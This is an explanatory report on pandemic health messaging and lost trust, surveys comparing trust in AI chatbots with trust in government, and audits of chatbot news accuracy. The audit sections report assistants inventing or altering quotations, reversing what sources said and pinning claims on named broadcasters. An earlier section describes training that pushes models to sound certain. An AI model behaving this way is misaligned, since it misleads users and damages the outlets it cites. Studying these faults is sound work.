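But the slogan may also have misled people about whether they could go to hospital. Hospitals were open for emergencies, and the government wanted people with heart attacks to use them. The Independent's *Government's 'stay at home' messaging may have cost thousands of lives* (2026) reports the Inquiry's finding that Cabinet Office officials wrote the slogan without input from health leaders. In its later report on healthcare, quoted in Newswav's *Covid-19 inquiry latest*, the Inquiry said the slogan "may have, inadvertently, sent the message that healthcare was closed". Some people stayed away even in life-threatening emergencies. Fear of catching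 the virus in hospital or burdening the staff also kept people away, so nobody can say how many deaths the slogan itself caused.

The government replaced the slogan as it eased the rules. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's full report (2025) reproduces "Stay Alert, Control the Virus, Save Lives" from July 2020 and "Hands, Face, Space" from September. By then the rules differed between the four nations and sometimes between neighbouring areas, and the Inquiry found that the public struggled to tell which rules applied and which were law rather than advice.

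Ministers often said that their decisions were "following the science". The Covid Inquiry says that such phrases gave the misleading impression that the government was acting solely on the advice of its scientific advisory group, when it was also weighing economic and social advice that it didn't publish (quoted on the local blog East Devon Watch, *Covid Inquiry*, 2025). The Inquiry thinks that this may have contributed to threats and abuse against scientists, whom people blamed for politicians' choices.

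Some of the damage was unrelated to the wording of official messages. The Inquiry found that alleged rule-breaking by ministers and advisers undermined public confidence. The BBC singles out the trip to Durham and Barnard Castle by Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser.

### What happens when officials admit doubt

Officials overstate their certainty partly because they expect to lose trust if they admit doubt. In several experiments, admitting doubt reduced trust less than officials tend to assume.

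The most thorough work began before the pandemic. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes four online experiments with 4,249 participants in total. In the first, one group read that an official report had put UK unemployment at 1,484,000. A second group also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third also read that there was "some uncertainty" and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Other participants read equivalent texts about tigers in India or global temperature.

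The numerical range made people see the number as less certain, as it should, but did not significantly reduce their trust in the number or the report's writers. The verbal statement of uncertainty reduced trust in the number substantially (*d* = 0.75) and trust in the writers slightly (*d* = 0.28). When van der Bles and colleagues pooled all four experiments, a numerical range had almost no effect on trust in the source (*d* = −0.03), while an explicit verbal statement reduced it slightly (*d* = −0.21). Words such as "estimated" did not reduce trust, but only because readers didn't notice that they expressed doubt.

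The researchers also tested a contested subject, migration from the EU. People who disliked immigration trusted the official figures less to begin with, but stating the uncertainty affected them in the same way as everyone else. The BBC then let the researchers vary a live news story. Some readers saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others that it had risen to an estimated 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Among the 1,531 who answered the survey, trust in the figure, the statisticians and the journalist was about the same in each group.

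BBC readers who answer surveys about labour statistics already trust statisticians, and unemployment figures rarely frighten people. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) therefore repeated the test with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it had no effect on trust in the source.

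These studies measure immediate reactions, but for officials who may have to change their advice, the reaction after the change matters more. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) tested that reaction. In November 2020, 328 UK adults were asked to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine. In one version, the representative said that the vaccine was 60% effective and that the country would be able to lift its restrictions. In the other, the representative said that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data didn't allow a more precise figure, and that restrictions might end. All participants then read that the best research put the vaccine's effectiveness nearer 40%.

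Before the bad news, both groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated. Afterwards both lost trust, but the group that had heard the confident version lost more (*d* = 0.34), and its willingness to be vaccinated fell further. Admitting some doubt limited the loss of trust even though the cautious announcement was also wrong, since 40% lies outside its range. The scenario was hypothetical, though, and the confident version also promised more, so some of the difference may be disappointment about the restrictions.

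A larger experiment had similar results. In December 2020, Stedtnitz and colleagues gave 2,165 people projections for COVID-19 vaccines, then an update that was worse than the headline figure but just inside the stated margin of error. Stating the margin did little harm at first and reduced the effect of the update.

*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) compared open with vague descriptions of vaccines in experiments with more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American. Openness about neutral or positive facts increased support for vaccination, while openness about a vaccine's drawbacks reduced it. Vague reassurance also reduced acceptance, and it lowered trust in health authorities and encouraged conspiracy beliefs. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen argues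 that the hesitancy produced by openness is based on reasons, so authorities can still answer it, and that they will need people's trust in the next crisis.

A health minister faces a trade-off when a vaccine has an unpleasant feature, because disclosing it will mean fewer vaccinations now but more trust later. A minister facing a rising death toll might reasonably give priority to vaccinations now. Petersen's results weaken the case for vagueness because vague messages don't increase vaccinations either. In a UK trial from April 2021, summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, people found a balanced account of benefits and risks no less trustworthy than a persuasive one, and those with neutral or negative views of the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy.

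Officials still shouldn't hedge everything. In a study by Böhm and colleagues in Science, reported in CIDRAP's *Words matter*, some of the 2,989 US participants read the wording that the CDC adopted in 2025, which says that studies haven't ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism. They rated vaccines as riskier and trusted the CDC less than participants who read the earlier, unequivocal page, and the effect was similar whatever their politics. The evidence against a link is about as settled as medical evidence gets, so expressing doubt about it misleads people, as the WHO's certainty did in 2020.

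### How far trust fell, and why

Trust in US health authorities and scientists fell, but the size of the fall depends on which group a survey asks about and on the starting date. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans how much confidence they have in scientists to act in the public's best interests. The share with at least a fair amount was 76% in 2016, 87% in April 2020, 73% in autumn 2023 and 76% in autumn 2024. The decline is large if measured from the first weeks of the pandemic, when people rallied behind experts, but there is hardly any if measured from 2016.

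Doctors seem to have lost more trust. *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Perlis et al., 2024) found, in repeated online surveys of more than 440,000 US adults, that the share with a lot of trust in doctors and hospitals fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024. Very few doctors had any part in the messages about masks or transmission, so either the agencies' mistakes reduced trust in the whole profession or the decline had another cause.

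Partisanship is the main rival to contradictory advice as an explanation for the loss of trust. Republicans and Democrats heard the same advice, but their views of scientists changed by different amounts. In Pew's surveys, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in scientists rose from 14% in April 2020 to 38% in autumn 2023, while Democrats' views changed far less. The decline among conservatives also began before the pandemic. In 2012 the sociologist Gordon Gauchat used surveys going back to 1974 to show that their trust in science had been falling while everyone else's stayed fairly steady.

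Agencies may still be partly to blame for the partisan pattern, because a mistake may do the most harm among people who already resent the policy it supports, and many conservatives resented school closures and vaccine mandates. SteelFisher and colleagues (2023) asked a representative sample of US adults in February 2022 why they did or didn't trust public health agencies. Low trust was associated mainly with the belief that recommendations were inconsistent and politically influenced, and less with whether an agency had controlled the virus. Of the two main complaints, only inconsistency is largely about messaging.

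In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, almost 35% of 763 people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those, about 91% called the communication incomprehensible and about 61% felt that key information was missing. These people were explaining their own distrust after the fact, and someone who had always disliked vaccines might well give the same answer.

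More recent figures are a poor guide to how messaging in 2020 affected trust. In a November 2025 survey of 1,006 adults, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans more likely to accept guidance from AMA than CDC* found that if the American Medical Association and the CDC gave conflicting advice on vaccine safety, 35% would be more likely to accept the AMA's and 16% the CDC's. By then the CDC had new political leadership and was at odds with most medical bodies. Some of the people who now doubt it probably defended it during the pandemic.

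The messaging probably contributed to the decline in trust, most of all among people already inclined to doubt. Its share can't be measured, because no country went through the same pandemic with the same policies and better messaging. The experiments show that a single overconfident announcement can reduce trust once it proves wrong, but they don't show whether these losses fade within weeks or accumulate over two years.

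In April 2022, CDC director Rochelle Walensky ordered a review of the agency, led by an official from outside it. When she announced the results that August, she told staff that "in our big moment, our performance did not reliably meet expectations". The planned reforms included releasing data faster and writing guidance in plain language.

Defenders of health agencies usually argue, correctly, that advice has to change when evidence does. This fully justifies the July 2021 mask guidance and partly justifies the April 2020 reversal. It doesn't justify the WHO's tweet or Walensky's interview, where the problem was that the first statement was too certain. Agencies can also prepare people for changes in advice. The uncertain announcement in Batteux's experiment, for example, included the warning that "there might be some things we don't know yet about the vaccine".

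### Whether assistants admit doubt

An AI assistant talks to far more people than a surgeon general does, and in an equally confident tone. In Batteux's experiment, unwarranted certainty did not increase trust at first, and it reduced trust only when people learned that the claim was wrong. Agencies lost trust this way because their statements were public. Scientists objected to Walensky's interview within days, newspapers reported it, and the CDC had to respond. No outside scientist reads an assistant's private conversations, so its maker has less reason than an agency to fear the consequences of overconfident answers.

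Relaying official sources faithfully doesn't solve this. An assistant that deferred to the WHO in April 2020 would have told people that the virus wasn't airborne. To do better, it would have had to report the WHO's position, note that specialists were disputing it, and say how strong the evidence was on each side.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) found that publicly available language models rarely expressed doubt when answering questions, even when they were wrong. When told to state their confidence, the models were wrong on an average of 47% of the answers they marked as confident. Companies have replaced those models several times since, so the error rate is out of date. Another finding may have held up better. In the human ratings that developers use to train assistants, raters were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. Training on such ratings would teach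 a model to sound sure, much as officials learn to sound sure from an anxious public.

AI systems can help users by expressing doubt. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of an imitation AI search engine. When its answers opened with a first-person expression of doubt, people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording, such as "it's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

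## What surveys show about use and trust

The effect of an overconfident assistant depends on how many people ask it questions and how many believe its answers. Most of the evidence on both comes from surveys, which agree fairly well about use but seem to contradict each other about trust. In one survey, hardly any Americans had much confidence in information from AI. In another, which covered people around the world, most respondents trusted chatbots and far fewer trusted politicians.

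### Who asks, and for what

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February. About half (49%) used AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and 24% used one every day. Pew reworded the question between the two surveys, so the size of the increase is approximate. The most common use was searching for information (42% of adults). Twenty percent had asked chatbots for medical advice and 13% used them for news, so in the United States assistants may compete more with health agencies than with newspapers.

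AI summaries at the top of search results reach more people. Sixty percent of adults in the same survey said they read them and 30% said they didn't. The other 10% weren't sure, which suggests that some people read AI answers without realizing it.

Few people rely on chatbots for news. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, weekly use for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, but only 1% called chatbots their main source. The survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*. It ran online and missed people without internet access, so the share of all adults who use chatbots for news is probably lower. Growth came mostly from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Southern and Eastern Europe, where people already get much of their news through platforms. In the youngest group, 17% used chatbots for news, compared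 with 5% in the oldest.

Heavy news readers are more likely to use chatbots for news. Among the most intensive news consumers, 18% did so, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. The share was also higher on the far left (16%) and the far right (15%), which the Reuters Institute attributes to these groups' greater interest in news.

These users most often ask a follow-up question (42%), which ranked first in 33 of the 45 markets where the Reuters Institute asked. Judging whether a source is reliable ranks especially high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is weak, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. People there may want an outside check on media they have reason to doubt.

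Americans increasingly consult chatbots about their government. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) reports a poll of 1,036 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, funded by the civic data group USAFacts. Eleven percent got information about the government from a chatbot at least daily, up from 6% in 2024, and 12% got it from federal agencies that often. Agencies still reach more people over a week (32%, compared with 22% for chatbots).

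The poll's respondents also said where they go first to check whether news about the midterm elections is true. Only 4% named a chatbot and 3% a federal agency, while 37% named an internet search. Since many searches now return an AI summary first, the 4% must understate how often people use an AI assistant to check.

### What Americans say they trust

The share of Americans with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in information from federal agencies fell from 18% in 2024 to 11% in 2026, according to USAFacts' *America's public data has a trust problem. Now what?* (2026). This was the largest fall among the 15 sources in the poll. Chatbots were the least trusted source, at 7%.

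As with health agencies after 2020, the overall fall in trust hides a partisan split. Between the two AP-NORC polls, taken before and after Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president, the share of Democrats with at least moderate trust in federal agencies fell from 72% to 41%, while the Republican share rose from 26% to 49%. Strong trust fell from 30% to 12% among Democrats and barely changed among Republicans (8% to 9%), so Democrats account for most of the overall drop from 18% to 11%. Many people evidently judge an agency's information by who is running the government.

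The decline did not leave agencies behind chatbots. Forty-four percent of adults still trust federal agencies at least moderately, compared with 29% for chatbots.

When AP-NORC asked how confident people were that information from AI is "reliable and factual", 9% were extremely or very confident and another 41% were somewhat confident. Half the public had at least some confidence, up from 35% two years earlier.

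Nine percent of Americans said they would be extremely or very likely to consider information factual if an AI bot or agent had verified it, compared with 17% for the media, 19% for federal agencies and 49% for scientists. Twenty percent found it easy to verify information from AI themselves, and 42% found it difficult.

Other American polls find little trust in AI on politics. In *Where Americans get and trust political information*, from Washington University in St. Louis, 12% of respondents trusted chatbots for political information most of the time or more, compared with 20% for social media and 37% for traditional media. More than half almost never trusted chatbots. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) found in June that 57% of voters had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate and unbiased information.

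### What the 58% figure means

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that collects public views on AI, seems to have found greater trust in AI chatbots than in elected officials. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that "58% of people trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives", and CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* repeated that wording. *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, in the newsletter Tech and Social Cohesion, instead reported that 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so.

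In the first version, 58% of people trust chatbots more than politicians, while in the second, 58% trust chatbots and some of them may trust politicians just as much.

The project's description of its method supports the second version. *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that the project asked people how far they trusted chatbots to act in their best interests, and describes the other figures as ratings of one actor at a time. Banks (2025), in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*, an article from the company that recruits the participants, also gives separate shares, 58% for chatbots and 30% for elected representatives. The Index therefore most likely turned two separate ratings into a comparison that participants had not been asked to make.

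The project asked for one direct comparison, whether AI could make better decisions for respondents than their government representatives. *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 37% thought it could. The project's year-end review, *Democracy and AI*, gives 58% for nearly the same question, about local elected representatives. The 58% figure looks like an error, because the project's other accounts give 37% or 38%.

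Trust in chatbots also varied between rounds. The 58% comes from a single round of just over 1,000 people, while *People are relying on AI for emotional support* gives 50% across three rounds, and the Index gives a general figure of 55%. Overall, in the project's samples, at least half of people trust chatbots to act in their best interests, and fewer than a third trust elected representatives to do so.

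### Why the surveys disagree

Much of the conflict between surveys comes from how they define trust. Asking whether a source will "act in your best interests" measures beliefs about its motives, while asking whether it is "reliable and factual" measures beliefs about its knowledge. Research on source credibility treats these as separate qualities, so one person can answer yes to one question and no to the other without contradiction.

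The surveys also compare AI with different institutions. Elected politicians have relatively little public trust, so people may trust an AI assistant more than a member of parliament without trusting it more than an election board. In the AP-NORC poll, 15% had strong trust in AI search results to report the outcome of the midterms accurately, close to the figures for Trump (17%) and Democratic candidates (19%), while 34% had strong trust in government certifications of the results. In the OECD's *Building Trust to Reinforce Democracy* (2022), a report on surveys in member countries, people likewise considered the civil service more trustworthy than national governments.

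This explains only part of the gap, though. The Collective Intelligence Project's participants put family doctors and public research institutions above chatbots, but civil servants below them. Civil servants are the closest thing on its list to an official source, so people may already trust the motives of assistants more than those of some officials.

The respondents differed too. AP-NORC used a probability sample, in which NORC draws respondents at random from a known population so that the results can be generalised to it. The margin of error was 4.1 percentage points. But the response rate was only 10.3%, and people who agree to take part may differ from those who don't.

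The Collective Intelligence Project recruits through Prolific, an online panel whose members are paid to take part in studies. Prolific sets regional quotas in proportion to the world's population. Where participants are hard to find, it accepts people from any country in the region, first come, first served. The quotas can give Southeast Asia its proper share of places, but they don't make panel members in Jakarta typical of Indonesians. Banks reports that about half of the participants use AI daily by choice. Pew, which asked a different question, found that 24% of US adults use chatbots daily. A panel with this many regular users will probably show more trust in AI than the public does.

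The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so proportional quotas leave room for roughly 40 Americans in a round of 1,000. That is too few to show much about Americans, while the AP-NORC poll covers only Americans. The project's regional results also need caution. On one question, about AI's effect on personal relationships, agreement ranged from 13% in Central Asia to 88% in Central America. A region with 1% of the world's people supplies about ten participants, so chance could produce some of that spread.

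Two surveys of Americans ranked trust in AI and government in opposite orders. In November 2025 the communications firm Proof Strategies polled 1,501 US adults. Government Technology reported that 37% trusted AI searches to provide reliable information, 31% trusted information from the US government, and 51% trusted local television. AP-NORC's poll ranked government above AI, but it asked about chatbots, and people may think of an AI search as Google with a summary attached. The order may also depend on how many people in each sample used AI. Neither ranking is solid enough to show whether Americans now trust AI more or less than their government.

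### Does using chatbots create trust in them?

The Reuters Institute found that 20% of people trust news from AI chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news was 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users.

The overall figure is an average of the two groups, weighted by their size. If *u* is the share of people who use chatbots, then

0.44*u* + 0.17(1 − *u*) = 0.20

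which gives 0.27*u* = 0.03, so *u* is about 11%. That fits the 10% who reported weekly use for news. (Because the published percentages are rounded, the true value could be anywhere from about 7% to 15%.) Overall trust sits close to the non-users' level because nearly nine people in ten are non-users.

Using a chatbot may create trust, perhaps because people find the answers better than they expected. If so, and if use rises to 50%, new users would come to resemble existing ones, and overall trust would be half of 44% plus half of 17%, or about 30%.

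The other possibility is that people who already trust chatbots adopt them first. In a group of 1,000 people today, about 111 use chatbots, and 49 of those users trust them. Of the 889 non-users, 151 trust them. If those 151 are among the next 389 people to start, and nobody changes their mind, there will be 500 users and overall trust will stay at 20%. Trust among users will fall from 44% to 40%, and trust among non-users will fall to zero.

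The Reuters Institute found that countries with more trust in chatbots also have more chatbot use. This could be because use builds trust or because people who already trust chatbots adopt them first. As more people adopt chatbots, trust among non-users should stay at 17% if use builds trust, but fall if trusting people adopt first. The cleanest test would be to question the same people before and after they start using a chatbot, which none of these surveys did. Both explanations are probably partly right, and use could also reduce trust, since people in experiments lost trust in a machine when they saw it make mistakes.

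AP-NORC found that confidence in AI information rose between 2024 and 2026 while use was rising, which weakly supports the idea that use creates trust. But the products also improved in those two years, and confidence may have risen because people noticed the improvement.

The same arithmetic accounts for some of the difference between samples. If half the members of a panel used chatbots, and users and non-users had the same views as in the Reuters Institute's survey, trust would be 30% in the panel and 20% among the public, solely because the panel had a larger share of chatbot users.

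Trust among users also depends on the question asked. In June 2025, about 14% of US adults in AI-using households trusted the information from AI, according to Census Bureau data cited by USAFacts. In a May 2026 poll of American voters, 59% of those who use AI for political information trusted it. The Census question covered a much broader group, and someone who uses AI to draft emails has no particular reason to believe it about politics.

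### Chatbots and candidates in the 2026 elections

Few voters planned to use chatbots to learn about candidates in the 2026 midterms. For Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), the polling firm Change Research surveyed 1,892 registered voters in May. Fifteen percent said they were likely to use a chatbot for this purpose, and 58% said they were very unlikely to. Far more were likely to turn to news articles (68%), Google Search (62%), conversations with friends, family or colleagues (62%) and candidates' own websites (57%).

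Caucus AI also asked whether AI tools or the candidates themselves gave more accurate information about political candidates. Of those surveyed, 36% chose the candidates, 14% chose AI tools, another 14% rated them equal, and 36% said neither was accurate. Younger voters and voters of colour were more favourable to AI. Nearly half of Black voters considered it at least as accurate as the candidates.

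Caucus AI argues that even 15% could decide a close race. That is arithmetically true, but voters who hadn't chosen a party for Congress were the least likely to use a chatbot (9%, compared with 15% of Democratic and 17% of Republican voters). An assistant is less likely to change a result if most of the people consulting it have already decided. But undecided voters were also less likely to use other sources, so a single chatbot answer might make up more of what they see.

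The poll also has a sampling problem, because Change Research recruited people through online advertisements and text messages. A second poll that month, by Anchor Change with the Rainey Center for Public Policy, found even less use. Anchor Change's newsletter article *Voters are using AI to fact-check* (2026) reports that 9% of voters had ever used AI to learn about politics or make a decision as a voter. Among those who had used it for politics or might do so, 44% would have it summarise news or political topics and 43% would have it check claims. This is the poll mentioned earlier in which 59% of users trusted the answers. Non-users trusted them much less, as in the Reuters Institute's survey.

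In a survey of 2,499 UK adults around the 2024 general election, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used chatbots to seek information relevant to their vote. Anchor Change reports that one in five UK adults used a chatbot or AI search to find information about the 2026 elections. That figure includes AI search, so growth can explain only part of the difference from 13%.

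These polls also help show whether assistants gain most among people who distrust established sources, or whether people who distrust one source tend to distrust others too. The American evidence supports the second possibility more. Independents were the most likely to say that neither AI nor candidates were accurate (56%) and the most likely to rule out using a chatbot (68%). The use of chatbots to judge sources in Hong Kong and Turkey suggests the opposite, so the answer may depend on whether people have other independent sources to turn to.

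### What people say and what they do

Stated trust is a poor guide to behaviour. In the AP-NORC poll, 42% of Americans got information about the government from social media every day, but only 12% had strong trust in it. Sixty-two percent had at some time used a federal government website to look something up, although only 11% had strong trust in information from federal agencies. People who say they distrust the government still get a form from the tax agency's website and rely on it. Epistemic authority is about whose word people act on, so a survey that asks about "the government" in general may miss much of the authority that agencies keep in practice.

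People's recollections are also unreliable. Those who can't tell whether they have read an AI summary can't accurately report how often they read one, and reports of how often people click through to an answer's sources are open to the same doubt.

Surveys can't show whether people's trust in chatbots is deserved. In Pew's survey, 28% of US adults thought chatbots made them better informed, and 5% thought chatbots made them less informed. Someone who had picked up a false belief from a chatbot would count it as knowledge and probably say they were better informed. The 59% of political users who trust chatbots' answers may have the best reason to, because they have tried the product, or they may be the people it has misled most often.

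These surveys also didn't cover what people would have done without the assistant. Someone who asked ChatGPT about a ballot measure might otherwise have read the official voter guide, asked a brother-in-law or skipped the question. Only in the first case would an official source have lost a reader. Just 1% of people call chatbots their main source of news, so most use probably adds to older habits for now. But that figure doesn't rule out that people have dropped one of several newspapers or stopped visiting a government page they used to check once a year.

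## Tests of how accurately assistants report the news

Audits come closer than surveys to showing whether chatbots deserve people's trust. Since 2025, broadcasters, startups, fact-checkers and academics have audited how assistants handle the news. Their main results range from about 4% of answers wrong, for the best chatbot in one test, to 90% of answers flawed in another. Much of this difference comes from test design.

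### How a news audit works

The best-documented test is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint project of the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages.

The organisers started with questions that audiences had typed into search engines, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" They kept the 30 on which the most participating newsrooms had published something, so that there would be a source to find. They didn't select for difficulty or try to trick the assistants. To coordinate so many newsrooms, the organisers had to fix the list well in advance, which left out most breaking stories, where assistants tend to do worst.

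Many of these broadcasters normally block AI companies from collecting their pages. They lifted the blocks while they generated the answers, between 24 May and 10 June 2025, and then restored them. They also began each question with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible". The organisers did this to see how assistants use a broadcaster's own reporting, but it makes the test different from ordinary use. Few people name a preferred broadcaster when they ask about the news, and an assistant that can't open a broadcaster's pages has to rely on other sources.

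The broadcasters used the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Without knowing which assistant had written each answer, 271 of their journalists scored 2,709 answers to the shared questions and 353 to local questions that some newsrooms added. They rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it falsely attributed editorial comment to the broadcaster. On each criterion an answer could have no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

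The headline figure counts every answer with at least one significant issue of any kind, so an answer with correct facts but no links counts the same as one with a false death toll.

### What the broadcasters found

By that count, 45% of answers had a significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

Gemini accounts for much of this. It had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, about twice the rate of any other assistant, and a significant sourcing issue in 72%. Without Gemini, the overall rate of significant issues falls from 45% to about 34%, and the rate of significant sourcing issues from 31% to about 18%. However, all four assistants had significant inaccuracies in 18% to 22% of their answers, so the overall inaccuracy rate doesn't depend on one bad product.

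Many of the mistakes came from treating old information as current. In late May 2025 three assistants told at least one broadcaster that Francis was still pope, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Copilot also told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on an article from 2006. Other errors came from leaving out a detail. ChatGPT told the Flemish broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the source, researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29, and climate change had made 25 of those worse.

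The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one newsroom to 67% at another. Each newsroom scored only about 120 answers to the shared questions, but chance alone would leave most newsrooms within about nine points of the average. Some of the remaining difference probably reflects how well the assistants work in each language, and some how strictly each newsroom scored. The BBC and EBU warn that they didn't design the study to separate these two effects.

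The BBC had run a smaller test of the same four assistants in December 2024, so its own results can be compared over time. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237. A drop that large is unlikely to be chance, and it happened even though the first round mostly used paid versions and the second used free ones. The share with significant inaccuracies fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance, and ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy at all. The second round had fewer fast-moving stories, which would have made it easier.

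The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No later round appears to have followed.

### Wrong claims under an outlet's name

Some sourcing faults are mild, such as an irrelevant link. Attributing a wrong claim to a named news organisation is more serious. Of the answers that drew on a participating broadcaster's material, 15% misrepresented it with a significant inaccuracy.

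Assistants sometimes invented or altered quotations. When the BBC asked Perplexity about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, two quotations in its answer appeared nowhere in the cited BBC articles and a third had been reworded. Some answers reversed what the source had reported. ChatGPT cited a Swiss broadcaster for the claim that the EU had repeatedly raised concerns about Hungary, but the broadcaster's article had reported that the EU was reluctant to criticise the country. Gemini presented Sweden's public broadcaster, SVT, as a critic rather than a reporter by listing "critics, including SVT" among those who think Viktor Orbán has undermined democracy. Perplexity found nothing on Georgian public television's site about whether Elon Musk gave a Nazi salute, and concluded that according to the broadcaster he had not.

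In 54% of its answers, Gemini made sourcing claims that were wrong or impossible to verify, while no other assistant did so in more than 4%. Typically it attributed information to a broadcaster but gave no link, or linked to a different source. BBC/EBU suspect this happened because the assistants were told to use a particular broadcaster's sources, and Gemini named the broadcaster without using them. If so, the test itself caused part of the 31%, and people who ask plain questions would see fewer such claims. The problem also occurs without that instruction. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025) compared eight AI search engines and found them all bad at citing news.

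Experiments on source credibility since 1951 have shown that people are more likely to accept a claim attributed to a source they trust, so an invented quotation does readers more harm when it carries the BBC's name. Journalists in the study reported that verifying a single answer could take several hours, longer than any ordinary reader will spend.

When an assistant misreports an outlet's story, the outlet suffers because people blame it too. In BBC research that BBC/EBU cite, 42% of UK adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors. People may be less harsh in practice than they expect to be, but the newsroom can do little to defend itself, since it doesn't know who saw the answer and can't correct it. ChatGPT, citing the BBC, told a user that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation only after the convicted man's exoneration,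 when the new investigation had actually begun during his appeal. A BBC journalist said such a mistake would normally lead to an editorial complaint. Here the police would have had no BBC article to complain about. In Norway, the public broadcaster NRK worried about invented links to its own site, because a reader who follows a dead link may suspect that NRK has quietly removed a story.

### Forum AI and the 90% figure

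In May 2026 the startup Forum AI published a much larger audit in *Introducing NewsBench*. Forum AI gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok 3,136 prompts on politics, foreign affairs, the economy, health, education and consumer matters, and collected 12,542 answers.

AI judges scored the answers that Forum AI calls "expert-judged", and experts did not read all of them. A bipartisan group of experts, including former Cabinet officials, economists, journalists and national security veterans, defined what a good answer looks like. Forum AI then calibrated the AI judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time. Forum AI calibrates its judges on the experts' reasoning as well as their verdicts, according to its *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts*.

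About 30% of answers contained at least one factual error. ChatGPT had the lowest error rate at 9%, followed by Gemini (25%), Claude (41%) and Grok (43%). Some errors would mislead any reader. For example, Gemini reported that health insurance premiums in Arkansas were rising by 65% to 67% when the approved average increase was about 22%. Other errors were smaller, such as stock prices off by a few dollars. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*, which reproduces some of Forum AI's charts, gives error rates of 26% for questions whose answers rarely change and 44% for breaking news.

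The assistants did worse on elections. Nearly 36% of their election answers had a factual error, with Grok's rate nearly 52%, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. About 54% therefore had no factual error and failed only for a partisan lean or a poor source, such as a state-controlled foreign outlet. Those are real faults, but identifying them depends much more on the experts' judgement than spotting a wrong date does. Anchor Change, whose author discloses being one of Forum AI's experts, reported the result under a headline calling the tools "wrong 90% of the time", although Forum AI found factual errors in only about 36% of election answers.

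In The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), a Bloomberg story, Anthropic responded that it would welcome the chance to review the underlying data and that it trains Claude to be politically even-handed. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not comment.

### One fact or a whole answer

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study from three months earlier, reported results that look quite different. Over a fortnight in February, the researchers wrote 25 questions a day for each of six regional BBC News services, using that day's articles. They put all 2,100 questions to six chatbots with web search switched on. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 95.6% of its answers right, just ahead of Grok 4 on 95.0%. Gemini 3 Pro got 93.7% right and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, while GPT-5 managed 85.0%.

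Grok was almost the best chatbot in Suzgun and colleagues' test and the worst in Forum AI's, while OpenAI's models showed the opposite pattern. The two tests used different model versions and different tasks. Suzgun and colleagues asked for one detail and offered five possible answers. Forum AI looked for any error in a full written answer, and longer answers have more chances to contain one. Suppose 98% of a chatbot's individual claims are right and its mistakes fall at random. The chance of at least one error is then 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, in an answer with five claims, and 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, in an answer with twenty. Two equally accurate chatbots could therefore get very different scores because one writes more. The share of answers with an error is still a fair measure of what readers take in, but it is a poor guide to how far to trust any particular sentence.

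The multiple-choice format also helped the chatbots. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options on one day's questions, the best systems' accuracy dropped by 11–13%. When they added a false detail to the question, as someone who half-remembers a story might, chatbots that had scored 88–96% on accurate questions scored between 19% and 70%, and they accepted the false detail up to 64% of the time.

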